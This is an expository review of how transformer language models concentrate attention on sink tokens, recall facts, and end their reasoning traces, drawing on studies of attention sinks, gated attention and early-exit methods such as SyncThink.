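# Attention concentration on salient tokens and premature termination of reasoning in language models

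## How a language model attends, recalls a fact and ends its reasoning

Attention concentration is the tendency of transformer language models to put a large share of their attention on a few tokens, the words and word pieces that make up a text. The transformer is the network design behind GPT-3 and most later language models. The first token in a text often receives this attention. Researchers call a token an attention sink when it gets a large attention weight although its meaning is of little use to the prediction. After someone edits a fact stored in the model, attention can also concentrate on the entity that the edit concerns. Premature termination of reasoning is a separate failure, in which a model stops reasoning before it has taken the steps needed for a correct answer.

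Attention concentration and premature termination of reasoning may be connected. If a small change to a model's weights makes it attend more to one entity in a question, it attends less to the rest, and reasoning that depends on the rest may end too early. Whether this happens depends on how the model stores and retrieves facts, how it divides its attention, and what ends its written reasoning.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

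A token is usually a word or part of one. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) give the example of the name Pietro Mennea, which becomes the four tokens Piet, ro, Men and nea. The models they study, GPT-2 and GPT-J, have vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens. Given a text, such a model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again for each further token.

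Inside the model, every token position has its own vector, a list of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers. It starts as the token's embedding, which the model learned in training. Each layer then computes something from the vectors and adds the result to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own, but whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. For a single layer the update is simply:

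new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix, W. Many researchers interpret this as a store of associations, in which the input produces a pattern called the key, k, and W maps it to a value, v, so that Wk ≈ v for many pairs at once. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) build on this interpretation in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, and warn that these keys and values are unrelated to those of attention, described below.

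Attention is the only part of the network that moves information between positions. In models that write from left to right, a mask restricts each position to itself and the positions before it, so only the last position has access to the whole text (*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, 2026). The final vector at that position determines the next token. The unembedding matrix turns this vector into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Because the vector is a sum and this step is linear apart from a rescaling, one can split any token's logit into the amounts that each layer added. The amount an attention layer adds is its attention contribution.

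### How an attention head divides its attention

An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel, each adding its own output to the stream. From the vector at every position, a head computes a query, a key and a value by multiplying with three learned matrices. To find how much position i should draw on an earlier position j, it takes the dot product of the query at i with the key at j, which is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, divides this product by the square root of the key's dimension, because very large products would leave the next step with gradients too small to learn from. That next step is the softmax, which turns the scores s into attention weights:

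weight of token j = exp(s_j) / sum of exp(s_k) over all visible tokens k

The weights lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. The head multiplies each value vector by its weight, adds the products, and passes the sum through an output matrix into the stream at position i.

In an invented example, a head at the last position of a text assigns scores to four tokens: 4 to the first token, 2 to an entity, 2 to a word that expresses a relation, and 0 to some other word. Then the entity's score rises to 5 and nothing else changes.

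| Token | Score before | Weight before | Score after | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 4 | 0.78 | 4 | 0.26 |
| Entity | 2 | 0.10 | 5 | 0.70 |
| Relation word | 2 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.03 |
| Other word | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.005 |

The exponentials of the original scores are about 54.6, 7.4, 7.4 and 1, which sum to 70.4. Raising the entity's score by 3 multiplies its exponential by about 20, to 148.4. The sum, which is the divisor for every token's weight, triples to 211.4. Every other token's weight, including the relation word's, therefore falls to a third of its former value, even though its score has not changed.

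In absolute terms, the entity's attention weight rises by 0.60, of which 0.52 comes from the first token and only 0.07 from the relation word. Whether a loss of 0.07 matters depends on what the head was copying from the relation word, which the attention weights don't show. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head reads from is separable from what it copies. Queries and keys determine where it reads, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies.

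Suppose that at full weight the first token's value vector would add 0.1 to the score of some output token, and the entity's would add 5. At the original weights, the first token then contributes about 0.08 and the entity about 0.5. The first token gets more than seven times as much attention as the entity but has less than a sixth of the effect. A large attention weight is therefore weak evidence of influence on its own, because the effect also depends on the value vector. A head also cannot attend to nothing, since its weights must sum to 1, and one explanation of attention sinks starts from that constraint.

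### How a model recalls where the Eiffel Tower is

Researchers describe a stored fact as a triple of subject, relation and attribute. In the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is located in", the subject is the Eiffel Tower, the words after it express the relation, and the attribute is Paris. Geva and colleagues give the following account of how the model gets from the subject and relation to the attribute.

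Recall begins at "Tower", the last token of the subject. Because of the mask, this is the earliest position at which the model has the whole name. There the early MLP layers add associations to the residual stream until the vector encodes many things about the subject. For this tower they might include France, Paris, iron and tourists. Geva and colleagues call this enrichment. It happens whatever the prompt goes on to ask, since the vector at "Tower" cannot depend on later words.

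Meanwhile, attention carries information about the relation from "is located in" to the final position, which predicts the next token. The vector there now encodes, roughly, that the next token should name a place. In the upper layers, heads at the final position form queries from this vector, attend to "Tower", and copy an attribute from its enriched vector to the final position. The heads' value and output matrices select the attribute that fits the relation from everything the vector at "Tower" encodes, and the score of "Paris" rises above those of competing tokens.

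Geva and colleagues traced this route with a method they call attention knockout. They set the attention scores between the final position and chosen positions, such as the subject's, to minus infinity, so that the softmax gives those positions zero weight. They did this for a window of neighbouring layers at a time, because information blocked in only one layer could still cross in another, and measured how far the probability of the right answer dropped. They studied only prompts that the model already completed correctly, and extraction by attention heads accounts for most but not all of those predictions.

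Meng and colleagues had earlier proposed a similar hypothesis, in which MLP layers in the middle of the network recall the fact at the subject's last token and attention at higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. Geva and colleagues give a larger role to the lower MLP layers, and they locate part of the link between subject and attribute in the parameters of the attention heads. The disagreement matters for knowledge editing because the editing methods ROME and MEMIT change only MLP weights. If attention heads also hold part of the fact, an edit has to work through parameters that it leaves unchanged.

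*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes relation heads, which attend from the final position to the relation words and hardly at all to the subject. They raise the scores of many attributes that fit the relation, whatever the subject is. For "is located in", they raise the scores of Rome and London as well as Paris. Other heads raise the scores of attributes associated with the Eiffel Tower, and Paris scores highest because it gains from both kinds of head. On this account, if extra attention to the entity took weight from the relation words in a relation head, as in the worked example, "Paris" and every other place name would lose some support relative to facts about the tower unrelated to its location.

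The logit lens, a common tool in this literature, applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to a vector from an intermediate layer (*MicroLens*, 2026). This shows which tokens the model would rank highest if the remaining layers did nothing. The result is approximate, especially in early layers.

Activation patching replaces one internal vector in a run with the vector from a run on a different prompt, and measures the effect on the output. For example, putting a vector from "The Eiffel Tower is located in" into a run on "The Colosseum is located in" would test whether that vector is enough to change the answer from "Rome" to "Paris". Meng and colleagues use a variant called causal tracing, which has three runs: a clean run, a run in which random noise corrupts the subject's embeddings, and a run with the same noise but a single clean vector restored. If restoring a vector brings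 back the right answer, that vector lies on the path by which the model recalls the fact. Patching thus tests whether the rest of the network uses a vector, while the logit lens shows only what can be read out of it.

### Reasoning traces and the end-of-thinking token

Recalling the tower's location takes one fact, but many questions require combining several. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, distinguishes two ways a model can do this. In implicit reasoning, all the steps happen inside the hidden vectors before the model writes its answer, so the number of layers limits the number of steps. In explicit reasoning, the model writes the steps down and later positions can attend to them, so the chain can have more steps than the network has layers.

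Reasoning models are language models trained to write out their reasoning before they answer. DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of its R1 model, with a template that asks for the reasoning first and then the answer (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). Fixed rules rewarded the model equally for a correct final answer and for enclosing its reasoning between an opening and a closing marker. The text between the markers is called the reasoning trace. *Entropy After ‹/Think› for reasoning model early exiting* (2025) reports that the trace often exceeds 5,000 tokens, whereas older models that were only told to think step by step tended to write a few hundred.

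The model selects the end-of-thinking token, which closes the reasoning trace, in the same way as any other token. The token has a score at every position, and if the software always picks the most probable token, the trace ends as soon as this one outscores all the rest. *ThinkBrake* (2025), a method for shortening traces, monitors the score gap between the end-of-thinking token and the strongest alternative at each sentence boundary, and closes the trace when the gap becomes small. The end-of-thinking token's score is a sum of contributions from the layers below. Attention can therefore affect the length of a trace directly, by adding to that score, or indirectly, by changing the content of the reasoning until stopping becomes the likely continuation.

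In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) intervene at the same point with a method they call budget forcing. They append the end-of-thinking token to stop the model's reasoning. To extend the reasoning, they block that token and can add the word "Wait" to the trace.

### Three things that go by the name of stopping early

**A model can end its reasoning too early.** In one example from Muennighoff and colleagues, a model was asked how many times the letter r occurs in "raspberry". It spelled the word out, skipped a letter, arrived at 2 and was about to end its reasoning trace. When the researchers blocked the end-of-thinking token and inserted "Wait" instead, the model went through the word again and found 3. This is a simple case of premature termination. A trace can also be short because the model stopped once it had solved the problem, which saves computation. To call a trace premature,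 one has to show that steps were missing, for instance by making the model continue and checking whether its answer improves.

**A model may give an intermediate answer instead of the final one.** Answering "What is the currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands?" takes one fact to get to France and another to get to the euro. A model that has to reply without writing out any steps may say "France". Pan and colleagues describe errors like this, in which the entity that links the two facts scores higher in the output than the correct answer. They also describe failures in which the model works out the first fact late, which would leave fewer layers for the second. In these errors the computation still runs through every layer, as it does for a correct answer, so the reasoning has not stopped halfway. There is also no written reasoning to measure and no end-of-thinking token to look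 for. An increase in such errors after an edit would show that the edit disturbs how the network combines facts, but not whether it also shortens a written chain of thought.

**Reasoning can continue after the end-of-thinking token.** Some methods save computation by inserting this token partway through a reasoning trace. In *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) examine cases in which the model keeps reasoning in the answer section until it generates its own end-of-thinking token. They call this spurious chain-of-thought (CoT) termination.

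A related problem arises in hybrid models, which can answer with or without a trace. Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, ask how much of the improvement from further training of the no-trace mode comes only from bringing back reasoning that the model could already do in its other mode. In both settings, counting the tokens before the end-of-thinking token misses part of the reasoning. If an edited model wrote shorter traces but kept working on the problem in its answers, a researcher using this count would wrongly conclude that it had stopped reasoning early.

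## The view that attention sinks hold attention a head does not need

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that the first token of a text often gets the largest attention weight in 98% of the heads of LLaMA and other widely used models. On one view, this attention is surplus. A head's weights must sum to 1 even when no token matches its query, so during training the head learns to put the remainder on the first token, where it does no harm. If this is right, a head can put most of its attention on one token without harming the reasoning, and concentration alone is no reason to expect a model to stop early.

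### The discovery of the sink

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found the effect while trying to run language models on endless text. The software stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache to avoid recomputing them, and the simplest way to limit the cache's size is to keep only the most recent tokens. When they did this with Llama-2-13B and a cache of 1,024 tokens, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token, rose to 5,158. It was 5.40 when they kept the first four tokens of the text and the latest 1,020. The words themselves mattered little, since replacing the first four tokens with linebreaks gave a perplexity of 5.60.

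Xiao and colleagues attribute this collapse to the softmax, not to the loss of anything vital in the first tokens. The first token accounts for much of the sum that divides every weight, so deleting it inflates all the others. In the worked example of the previous section, where the first token starts with a weight of 0.78, deleting it would multiply each remaining weight by about 4.5. The heads would then copy far too much from tokens that they normally almost ignore. The damage varies between models. For Falcon-7B, with a cache of 2,048 tokens, perplexity rose only from 12 to 18. According to Xiao and colleagues, the sink forms at the start of the text because the mask leaves the first token visible from every position, which makes it the easiest one to train as a sink.

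Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) measured how common sinks are in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. They count a head as having a sink if the first token receives an average attention weight above 0.3. By this measure, 99% of the heads in LLaMA3-8B have a sink on ordinary text, and 91% have one on random sequences of tokens. Gu and colleagues also trained small models of about 60 million parameters from scratch. The sink appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of a 20,000-step run, but it did not appear when they trained on too little data. In larger released models, the sink changed little when a base model was trained further into a chat model.

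In their most telling experiment, Gu and colleagues gave every head an extra key that belongs to no token. The model could learn this key, but its value vector was fixed at zero, so attention to it added nothing to the head's output. After training, 73% of heads had their sink on the extra key and none had one on the first token, while the model's prediction error stayed the same. The extra key therefore served these heads as well as the first token had. When the extra key had a large fixed value vector instead, the sink went back to the first token, evidently because heads can't use a key for surplus attention if it adds something substantial to their output.

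They then removed the constraint that a head's weights must sum to one. Sigmoid attention computes each weight separately, so all of a head's weights can be close to zero at once. In the small models, the sinks disappeared with sigmoid attention and came back when Gu and colleagues divided the sigmoid weights by their sum. At 1 billion parameters, the largest size they tried, sigmoid attention reduced the share of heads with a sink from 45% to 2.5%, and validation loss rose slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10.

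### How the first token becomes the sink

The softmax explains why a head needs somewhere to put spare attention, but not how the first token comes to receive it. In Llama-2-7B, the vector at the first token suddenly becomes much longer around layer 2, and attention to that token jumps at the same layer. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces both changes to the attention mask.

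The first token can attend only to itself, so a head's output there is a single value vector. At later positions the output is a weighted average of several value vectors, which lowers its variance. With equal weights on n unrelated vectors, for example, the variance falls to 1/n of a single vector's. After attention in layer 1, the first token therefore has much higher variance than later tokens. The MLP in the same layer contains a few neurons with exceptionally large weights, which Li and colleagues call super neurons. One of them responds strongly to the first token and hardly at all to later tokens, and it writes most of its output into a few dimensions of the token's vector.

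Before the next attention layer, a normalisation step rescales the vector to a standard size. By then, one dimension is 263 times as large as the average dimension. This dimension almost completely determines the key that each head computes, so the first token has nearly the same key whatever the text. In many heads, the queries consistently point in the direction of that key, which creates a sink.

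Li and colleagues tested this account by trying to create sinks elsewhere. When they stopped a token in the middle of a text from attending to any earlier token, it became a sink. The same happened when they amplified the difference between its attention output and the average output. Multiplying the whole output by the same factor had no such effect, which rules out the explanation that any long vector attracts attention. Both methods also worked in Llama-3-8B. The account also fits Gu and colleagues' finding that the sink vanishes in LLaMA and Mistral models when the text is a single repeated token. Averaging identical vectors does not reduce their variance, so every position resembles the first and none stands out.

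The identity of the first token hardly matters here. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) similarly reports that removing the special marker many models place at the start of a text weakens the sink only in the shallowest layers, because whatever token now comes first takes over as the sink.

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) describes a different mechanism for the first-token sink in the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. GPT-2 adds a learned constant, the query bias, to every query in a head. Part of each attention score is therefore the dot product of the query bias with the key of the token being attended to, and this part is the same whichever position is attending. GPT-2 also adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding, and the first MLP layer turns the vector for position 1 into one with huge values in three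 coordinates. The key matrices in later layers map these coordinates onto the direction of the query bias, so the dot product is unusually large for the first position.

Ran-Milo and colleagues disabled the parts of this circuit one at a time on 300 short passages of prose, mathematics and code. The table shows the mean attention weight from tokens in the second half of a passage to the first position, in layers 4 to 11 of 12.

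| Change to GPT-2 | Weight on first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.56 |
| Remove the query bias | 0.25 |
| Give position 1 the position vector of position 2 | 0.02 |
| Swap the position signals of positions 1 and 2 after the first MLP | 0.04 |
| Zero the three matching columns of the key matrices | 0.37 |
| Zero three random columns of the key matrices | 0.56 |
| Erase the first token's own embedding but keep its position | 0.56 |

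The last row shows most clearly whether the sink depends on the word's content, because erasing the word leaves the sink as strong as before. The circuit does not fully explain the sink even in GPT-2, since a good part of the sink remains without the query bias.

No single part of the circuit is necessary for sinks in general. Many models with strong sinks have no query bias, Gu and colleagues found sinks in models without position encoding, and other researchers have found them in transformers without MLP layers. Ran-Milo and colleagues infer that sinks meet a computational need, which training satisfies with whatever components are available. They acknowledge that their experiments show how a sink can arise but don't identify that need.

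### When softmax attention cannot do without a sink

Attention heads may need a way to do nothing. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) points to a head in Gemma 7B that becomes active at apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token. A head in Llama-2-7B is active on computer code, but on Wikipedia text its attention concentrates on the first position. Ran-Milo reduces this behaviour to a simple task and proves that a softmax model can solve it only with a sink.

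Each input is a sequence of at least four vectors. The first vector is always the same, one of the others, at a random position, is the trigger, and the rest are ordinary. Some coordinates of each vector record which of these three types it is. In the trigger and the ordinary vectors, the other coordinates are random, drawn from a continuous distribution with bounded density. The model must output the average of all vectors so far except the first when it reaches the trigger, and zero at every other position. Its error is the largest deviation from the correct output at any position in any possible input.

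The theorem for a single attention layer is that a softmax model with low enough error must almost always have a sink that takes nearly all the attention at non-trigger positions. Formally, for any ε and δ above zero, there is an error level η such that every softmax model with error at most η gives the first token a weight of at least 1 − ε at all non-trigger positions, with probability at least 1 − δ.

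The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at some non-trigger position the model puts noticeable weight on an ordinary vector. The output there has to be almost zero. Different vectors' contributions might cancel in one long sequence, but the model must also be right on shorter ones, where there is less to cancel and each remaining weight is at least as large. So the value matrix has to map that vector almost to zero. Because the content is random, the same holds for a whole set of vectors, including two that differ clearly in a single coordinate. When each of these two is placed directly before a trigger, the correct averages differ, but the value matrix maps both vectors almost to zero. The trigger's own contribution can't restore the difference, since it always lies along one fixed direction. The model therefore gives nearly the same output in both cases, apart from that direction, and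 must be wrong at least once.

For models with several layers, Ran-Milo proves a weaker result: at least one layer must have a sink at some non-trigger position. He also constructs a model that solves the task exactly with no attention to the first token. It uses ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and doesn't force the weights to sum to 1. Consistent with these results, trained softmax models formed strong sinks on sequences of 16 vectors and trained ReLU models formed none, although in a softmax model with four layers of four heads, at least one head had no sink.

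The networks in the proofs consist only of attention layers, with one head per layer and no residual stream. The task is artificial, so the proofs apply to language models only to the extent that their heads do something similar. A head that always has something useful to copy needs no sink. The first vector is also the only one in the task with fixed content, so the proofs don't show where sinks form in texts that contain other constant tokens. Ran-Milo suggests looking at the special tokens of reasoning models, which later sections discuss.

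In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) removed almost all of the sink from a model by changing only its training objective. They conclude that the objective, not the architecture, produces the sink. Their models have only about a million parameters, but the result is compatible with the theorem that softmax attention requires a sink only if the task requires heads to do nothing some of the time.

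Evidence from Mamba is harder to reconcile with an explanation based on the softmax. Mamba is a state-space model that carries information forward in a running state and has no softmax attention. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports a concentration on the first token that increases with depth and dominates the final layers. Ran-Milo cites earlier work that found no sinks in Mamba-based models, so the matter is unsettled. If the newer finding holds up, normalised weights are one of several causes of sinks.

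### How much a sink adds to a head's output

If sinks hold surplus attention, they should have little effect on what a head writes into the residual stream, which is possible if their value vectors are small. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) cites an early sign of this weak effect in BERT, an older transformer. BERT's separator tokens attract very large attention weights, but changing those weights made no difference to its predictions.

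Suppose the sink has weight α and a value vector of length s, and no other value vector is longer than m. Then the head's output can be no longer than αs + (1 − α)m. With α = 0.95, s = 0.1 and m = 1, the limit is 0.145, so the head is almost switched off. In LLaMA3-8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens, even though the first token's residual stream vector is much longer. The sink attracts attention because the direction of its key lines up with the queries.

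*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) measures the effect in vision-language models, which convert an image into tokens and process them together with text. In these models, sinks also form on some image tokens. Where every layer has access to the whole input, a sink's value vector is less than a tenth as long as that of the median image token. Such sinks receive 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but contribute only 3% to 16% of the output vector's length. Removing them from Qwen3-VL-8B changed none of its answers on a visual benchmark.

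If this view is right, surplus attention should also move to another sink when its usual one is missing. *VisiPruner* (2025) describes an example of this. The image sinks held a total attention weight of 0.053, and removing them increased the weight on the text sinks by 0.051, so hardly any of the freed attention went to tokens with content.

Some heavily attended tokens have a larger effect on the output. In some layers of Gemma 4, a sliding window limits each position to the tokens shortly before it, so the usual text sink is out of reach. In these layers, the image sinks have value vectors of ordinary length and supply most of the output. Removing them changes the output's direction substantially, leaving a cosine similarity to the original of between 0.02 and 0.67. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that only some sinks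 help to detect false statements by a model, and that these tend to occur where the value vectors are large.

A sink's value vector still affects the output even when it is short. *Contribution Weights* (2026) shows that this vector tends to point away from those of the other tokens, so it cancels part of what they contribute. As a result, the output is smallest at a sink weight somewhat below 1. In a hypothetical case where the sink's vector has length 0.1, the average of the other vectors has length 1, and the angle between them is 120 degrees, the output is smallest at a sink weight of 0.95. Its length there is 0.08, compared with 0.1 at full weight, so the effect is minor for a value vector this short.

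*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026), which studies models that process sound and video as well as text, challenges this view more seriously. Suppressing the sinks did not improve performance, which is what one might expect if sinks are idle. But rotating each head's output towards the direction of the sink's value vector did improve it. That direction apparently carries information the model can use, which it would not if the sink only held attention that heads did not need.

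### What happens to performance without sinks

Removing a sink from a trained model is a poor test of whether sinks matter, because the rest of the network has adapted to it. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many heads devoted to the sink appear redundant, yet deleting the start marker can seriously harm a model trained with it throughout. A more informative test is to train models that do not need a first-token sink.

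One approach is to give the model a dedicated sink. Xiao and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model with an extra learned token at the start of every text. The model could then process long streams with only that token and the most recent ones in its cache, whereas an ordinary model needed several initial tokens. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports consistent improvements from a similar token in diffusion language models, which don't generate text strictly from left to right and whose sinks otherwise shift between positions. At larger scale, a dedicated sink may only partly replace the first token. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a test of the method used in OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, which adds a learned term to the softmax's denominator to absorb spare attention. The term absorbed it in some heads, but in others the first token remained the sink, and MiniMax left the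 term out of its final design.

Another approach is to change the attention computation. Li and colleagues tested this in models with 152 million parameters. With sigmoid attention, the sink was suppressed, but the models learned more slowly and ended with a higher loss than with softmax. Adding a normalisation step after each head, which gives the first token's output the same scale as the rest, greatly reduced the sink and lowered the average validation loss over four training runs from 2.78 to 2.74.

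In the largest controlled test, *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiply each head's output by gates, which are factors between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the vector at the attending position. Gates near 0 let a head write almost nothing without attending to a sink. The researchers trained several versions of a model with 15 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens and tested them on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

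| Version | Attention to first token | Perplexity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.7% | 6.03 | 58.8 | 52.9 |
| Separate gates for each head | 4.8% | 5.76 | 60.8 | 55.3 |
| One gate shared by all heads | 30.1% | 5.80 | 60.1 | 53.2 |
| Gates that stay above 0.5 | 45.1% | 5.90 | 60.1 | 52.8 |

The model with the weakest sink did best on every measure, but this doesn't prove that sinks are harmful. The gates in the last row stay above 0.5, so they can't switch a head off, and the sink remained almost as strong as without gates. Perplexity still improved nearly half as much as with the full gates, and MMLU more than half as much. Qiu and colleagues attribute such gains to the extra nonlinearity that a gate introduces.

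Few studies have tried to reproduce the effect elsewhere. Rizwan and colleagues found that gates did not reproduce it in their million-parameter models. Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, combines gated attention with layers that use no softmax. According to Rizwan and colleagues, its developers published only benchmark scores and no measurements of the sink.

On long texts, the effect of gates depends on whether the model was trained on texts of that length. Qiu and colleagues trained two smaller models further on texts of 32,000 tokens. On RULER, a test of long-context use, the model with gates then scored 79.8 and the one without scored 79.5. A reasoning trace of 5,000 tokens is well within that length. When both models were extended to 128,000 tokens by rescaling the position encoding, the gated model scored 58.8 and the other 31.7. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a model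 with sinks relies on them to balance its attention and can't adjust when the position encoding changes.

The results on reasoning are mixed. In the 15-billion-parameter comparison, only the version with separate gates clearly improved on GSM8K. In a 48-layer model of 1.7 billion parameters trained on 400 billion tokens, adding the same gates at an unchanged learning rate lowered the GSM8K score slightly, from 33.0 to 32.4. With a trillion training tokens, adding the gates raised the score from 32.2 to 36.7. These scores measure correct answers, and Qiu and colleagues did not report how many reasoning steps the models took or where they stopped. The results show that models with almost no first-token sink can solve multi-step problems about as well as models with one, or better, but they provide no evidence that a first-token sink makes a model end its reasoning early.

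## The view that attention to boundary and answer tokens ends the reasoning

The first token can act as an attention sink, taking most of a head's attention while adding almost nothing to the head's output. Other heavily attended tokens, such as the end-of-thinking token and any phrase or letter in the trace that states a conclusion, may have more effect. On this view, a model's switch from reasoning to answering depends on attention to such tokens. If so, anything that moves attention towards them could end the reasoning early.

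Attention to the end-of-thinking token cannot explain why the model wrote that token, because the model cannot attend to a token that does not yet exist. This attention may still affect whether the model then answers or goes on reasoning, and most of the evidence concerns this later stage.

### The end-of-thinking token as a bottleneck

In *SyncThink*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) draw the most direct connection between attention sinks and the end of reasoning. They call the end-of-thinking token a "reasoning attention sink" and argue that the model condenses its reasoning trace into this token and answers from it. They studied distilled versions of R1, smaller Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek-AI trained on R1's output.

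The attention maps come from single GSM8K problems. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the early layers spread attention evenly over the trace. Deeper layers shift it to the markers at the trace's boundaries, and at layer 29 it concentrates on the end-of-thinking token, with very little on any reasoning token.

A large attention weight does not always have a large effect, so Li and colleagues also computed saliency, which is each attention weight multiplied by the gradient of the model's loss with respect to that weight. Saliency estimates how much the loss would change without the connection. Most of it lay on a two-step route from the reasoning to the end-of-thinking token and then to the answer, with almost none on the direct route from reasoning to answer. Saliency peaked in layers 1 and 2 and was low on every route above layer 20.

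The attention and saliency results fit together less well than the bottleneck account requires. At layer 29, where the attention map shows the concentration, saliency has already faded. An ordinary sink that holds surplus attention would show the same pattern of heavy attention with little effect. The case for a bottleneck therefore rests on the saliency in earlier layers, where attention is more even. The name "reasoning attention sink" is also misleading, because the content of a token that summarised the trace would matter, while the content of the sinks that Xiao and colleagues discovered hardly does.

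SyncThink is also a method for shortening traces, and its stopping rule doesn't use attention. At each step, it ranks all tokens in the vocabulary by score, counting from 0, and finds the rank R of the end-of-thinking token. It inserts that token as soon as

R ≤ t × exp(−0.8 H)

Here t is the number of steps so far, capped at a maximum, and H is the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is high when many continuations are plausible. At step 400, the end-of-thinking token's rank must be 400 or lower if the next token is certain, 80 or lower if the entropy is 2, and 16 or lower if the entropy is 4. The rule becomes more permissive as the trace grows, and it can end a trace while hundreds of tokens outrank the end-of-thinking token. Li and colleagues report that increasing the constant 0.8 shortens traces, but in their published formula a larger constant makes the condition harder to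 meet and should lengthen them.

They justify such early stopping with a delay they call cognitive lag. On BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, cutting the trace at about 60% of its length gave nearly full accuracy, although the median rank of the end-of-thinking token was still around 1,000. The table compares full traces with SyncThink, showing accuracy in percent and the number of generated tokens in brackets. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

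| Benchmark | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.6 → 87.5 (440 → 383) | 93.3 → 93.0 (493 → 442) | 78.5 → 78.3 (498 → 419) |
| MMLU | 61.2 → 59.1 (1,676 → 643) | 81.6 → 78.0 (1,465 → 852) | 62.8 → 60.0 (2,076 → 872) |
| GPQA | 30.3 → 38.4 (5,444 → 1,116) | 43.4 → 47.0 (5,300 → 1,764) | 24.2 → 33.8 (5,978 → 1,602) |
| BBH | 65.9 → 63.0 (1,005 → 541) | 85.3 → 83.8 (1,287 → 817) | 73.3 → 67.7 (1,445 → 796) |
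| Average | 61.2 → 62.0 (2,141 → 671) | 75.9 → 75.5 (2,136 → 969) | 59.7 → 60.0 (2,499 → 922) |

Li and colleagues' main result, an average accuracy of 62.0%, is for the 7B Qwen model alone. In all three models, accuracy fell on every benchmark except GPQA. Full traces on GPQA averaged more than 5,000 tokens under a limit of 8,192, so some probably ran out of space before reaching an answer. Two of the three models also scored higher on GPQA with no reasoning. Stopping early may have helped on GPQA partly by leaving room for an answer.

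On MMLU and BBH, the lower scores suggest that SyncThink sometimes removed steps that the model needed. Cruder cuts lowered accuracy more. When Li and colleagues stopped every trace at a quarter of its length, each model's average accuracy was lower than with no reasoning. The 7B Qwen model averaged 54.9%, against 58.9% without a trace. These losses show how much premature termination can reduce accuracy, but they were caused by a rule about ranks rather than a change in attention.

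### What the answer takes from the trace

Another study of distilled R1 models contradicts the bottleneck account. In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured where answer tokens attend on 100 competition mathematics problems from MATH-500, averaging over all layers and heads. A substantial share of the attention went to the reasoning trace and a noticeable share to the attention sink at the start of the text, but very little went to the end-of-thinking token. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this token more likely marks a boundary than stores a summary.

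The two groups may disagree partly because they display attention differently. Zhang and colleagues add up the weights over the whole trace, while SyncThink's maps show each token separately. Suppose an answer token gives a weight of 0.0003 to each of 1,000 reasoning tokens and 0.02 to the end-of-thinking token. On a map, the end-of-thinking token stands out because it has almost 70 times the weight of any single reasoning token, but the reasoning tokens together receive 15 times as much weight as it does. Even so, an average over 100 problems is better evidence of the general pattern than maps of single examples.

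The heads that attend most to the trace are mainly in the middle layers, such as layers 8 to 16 of the 8B Llama model. Zhang and colleagues call them reasoning-focus heads. As the model writes its answer, their attention moves along the trace from beginning to end. It often stops near a "wait" or an "alternatively", where the model had finished a solution and begun a check or a new attempt.

One of these heads may help to explain an error. A model with 1.5 billion parameters was asked to simplify 4(3r³ + 5r − 6) − 6(2r³ − r² + 4r) and write the result as Ar² + Br + C. The correct result is 6r² − 4r − 24, but the model wrote in its trace that C is 0 and left out the −24. When it wrote this, a reasoning-focus head attended strongly to an earlier remark that 0r³ is just 0 and can be ignored. The model had apparently confused the vanished cubic term with the constant. This is a single observation,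 and nobody tested whether the error disappears when the head attends elsewhere.

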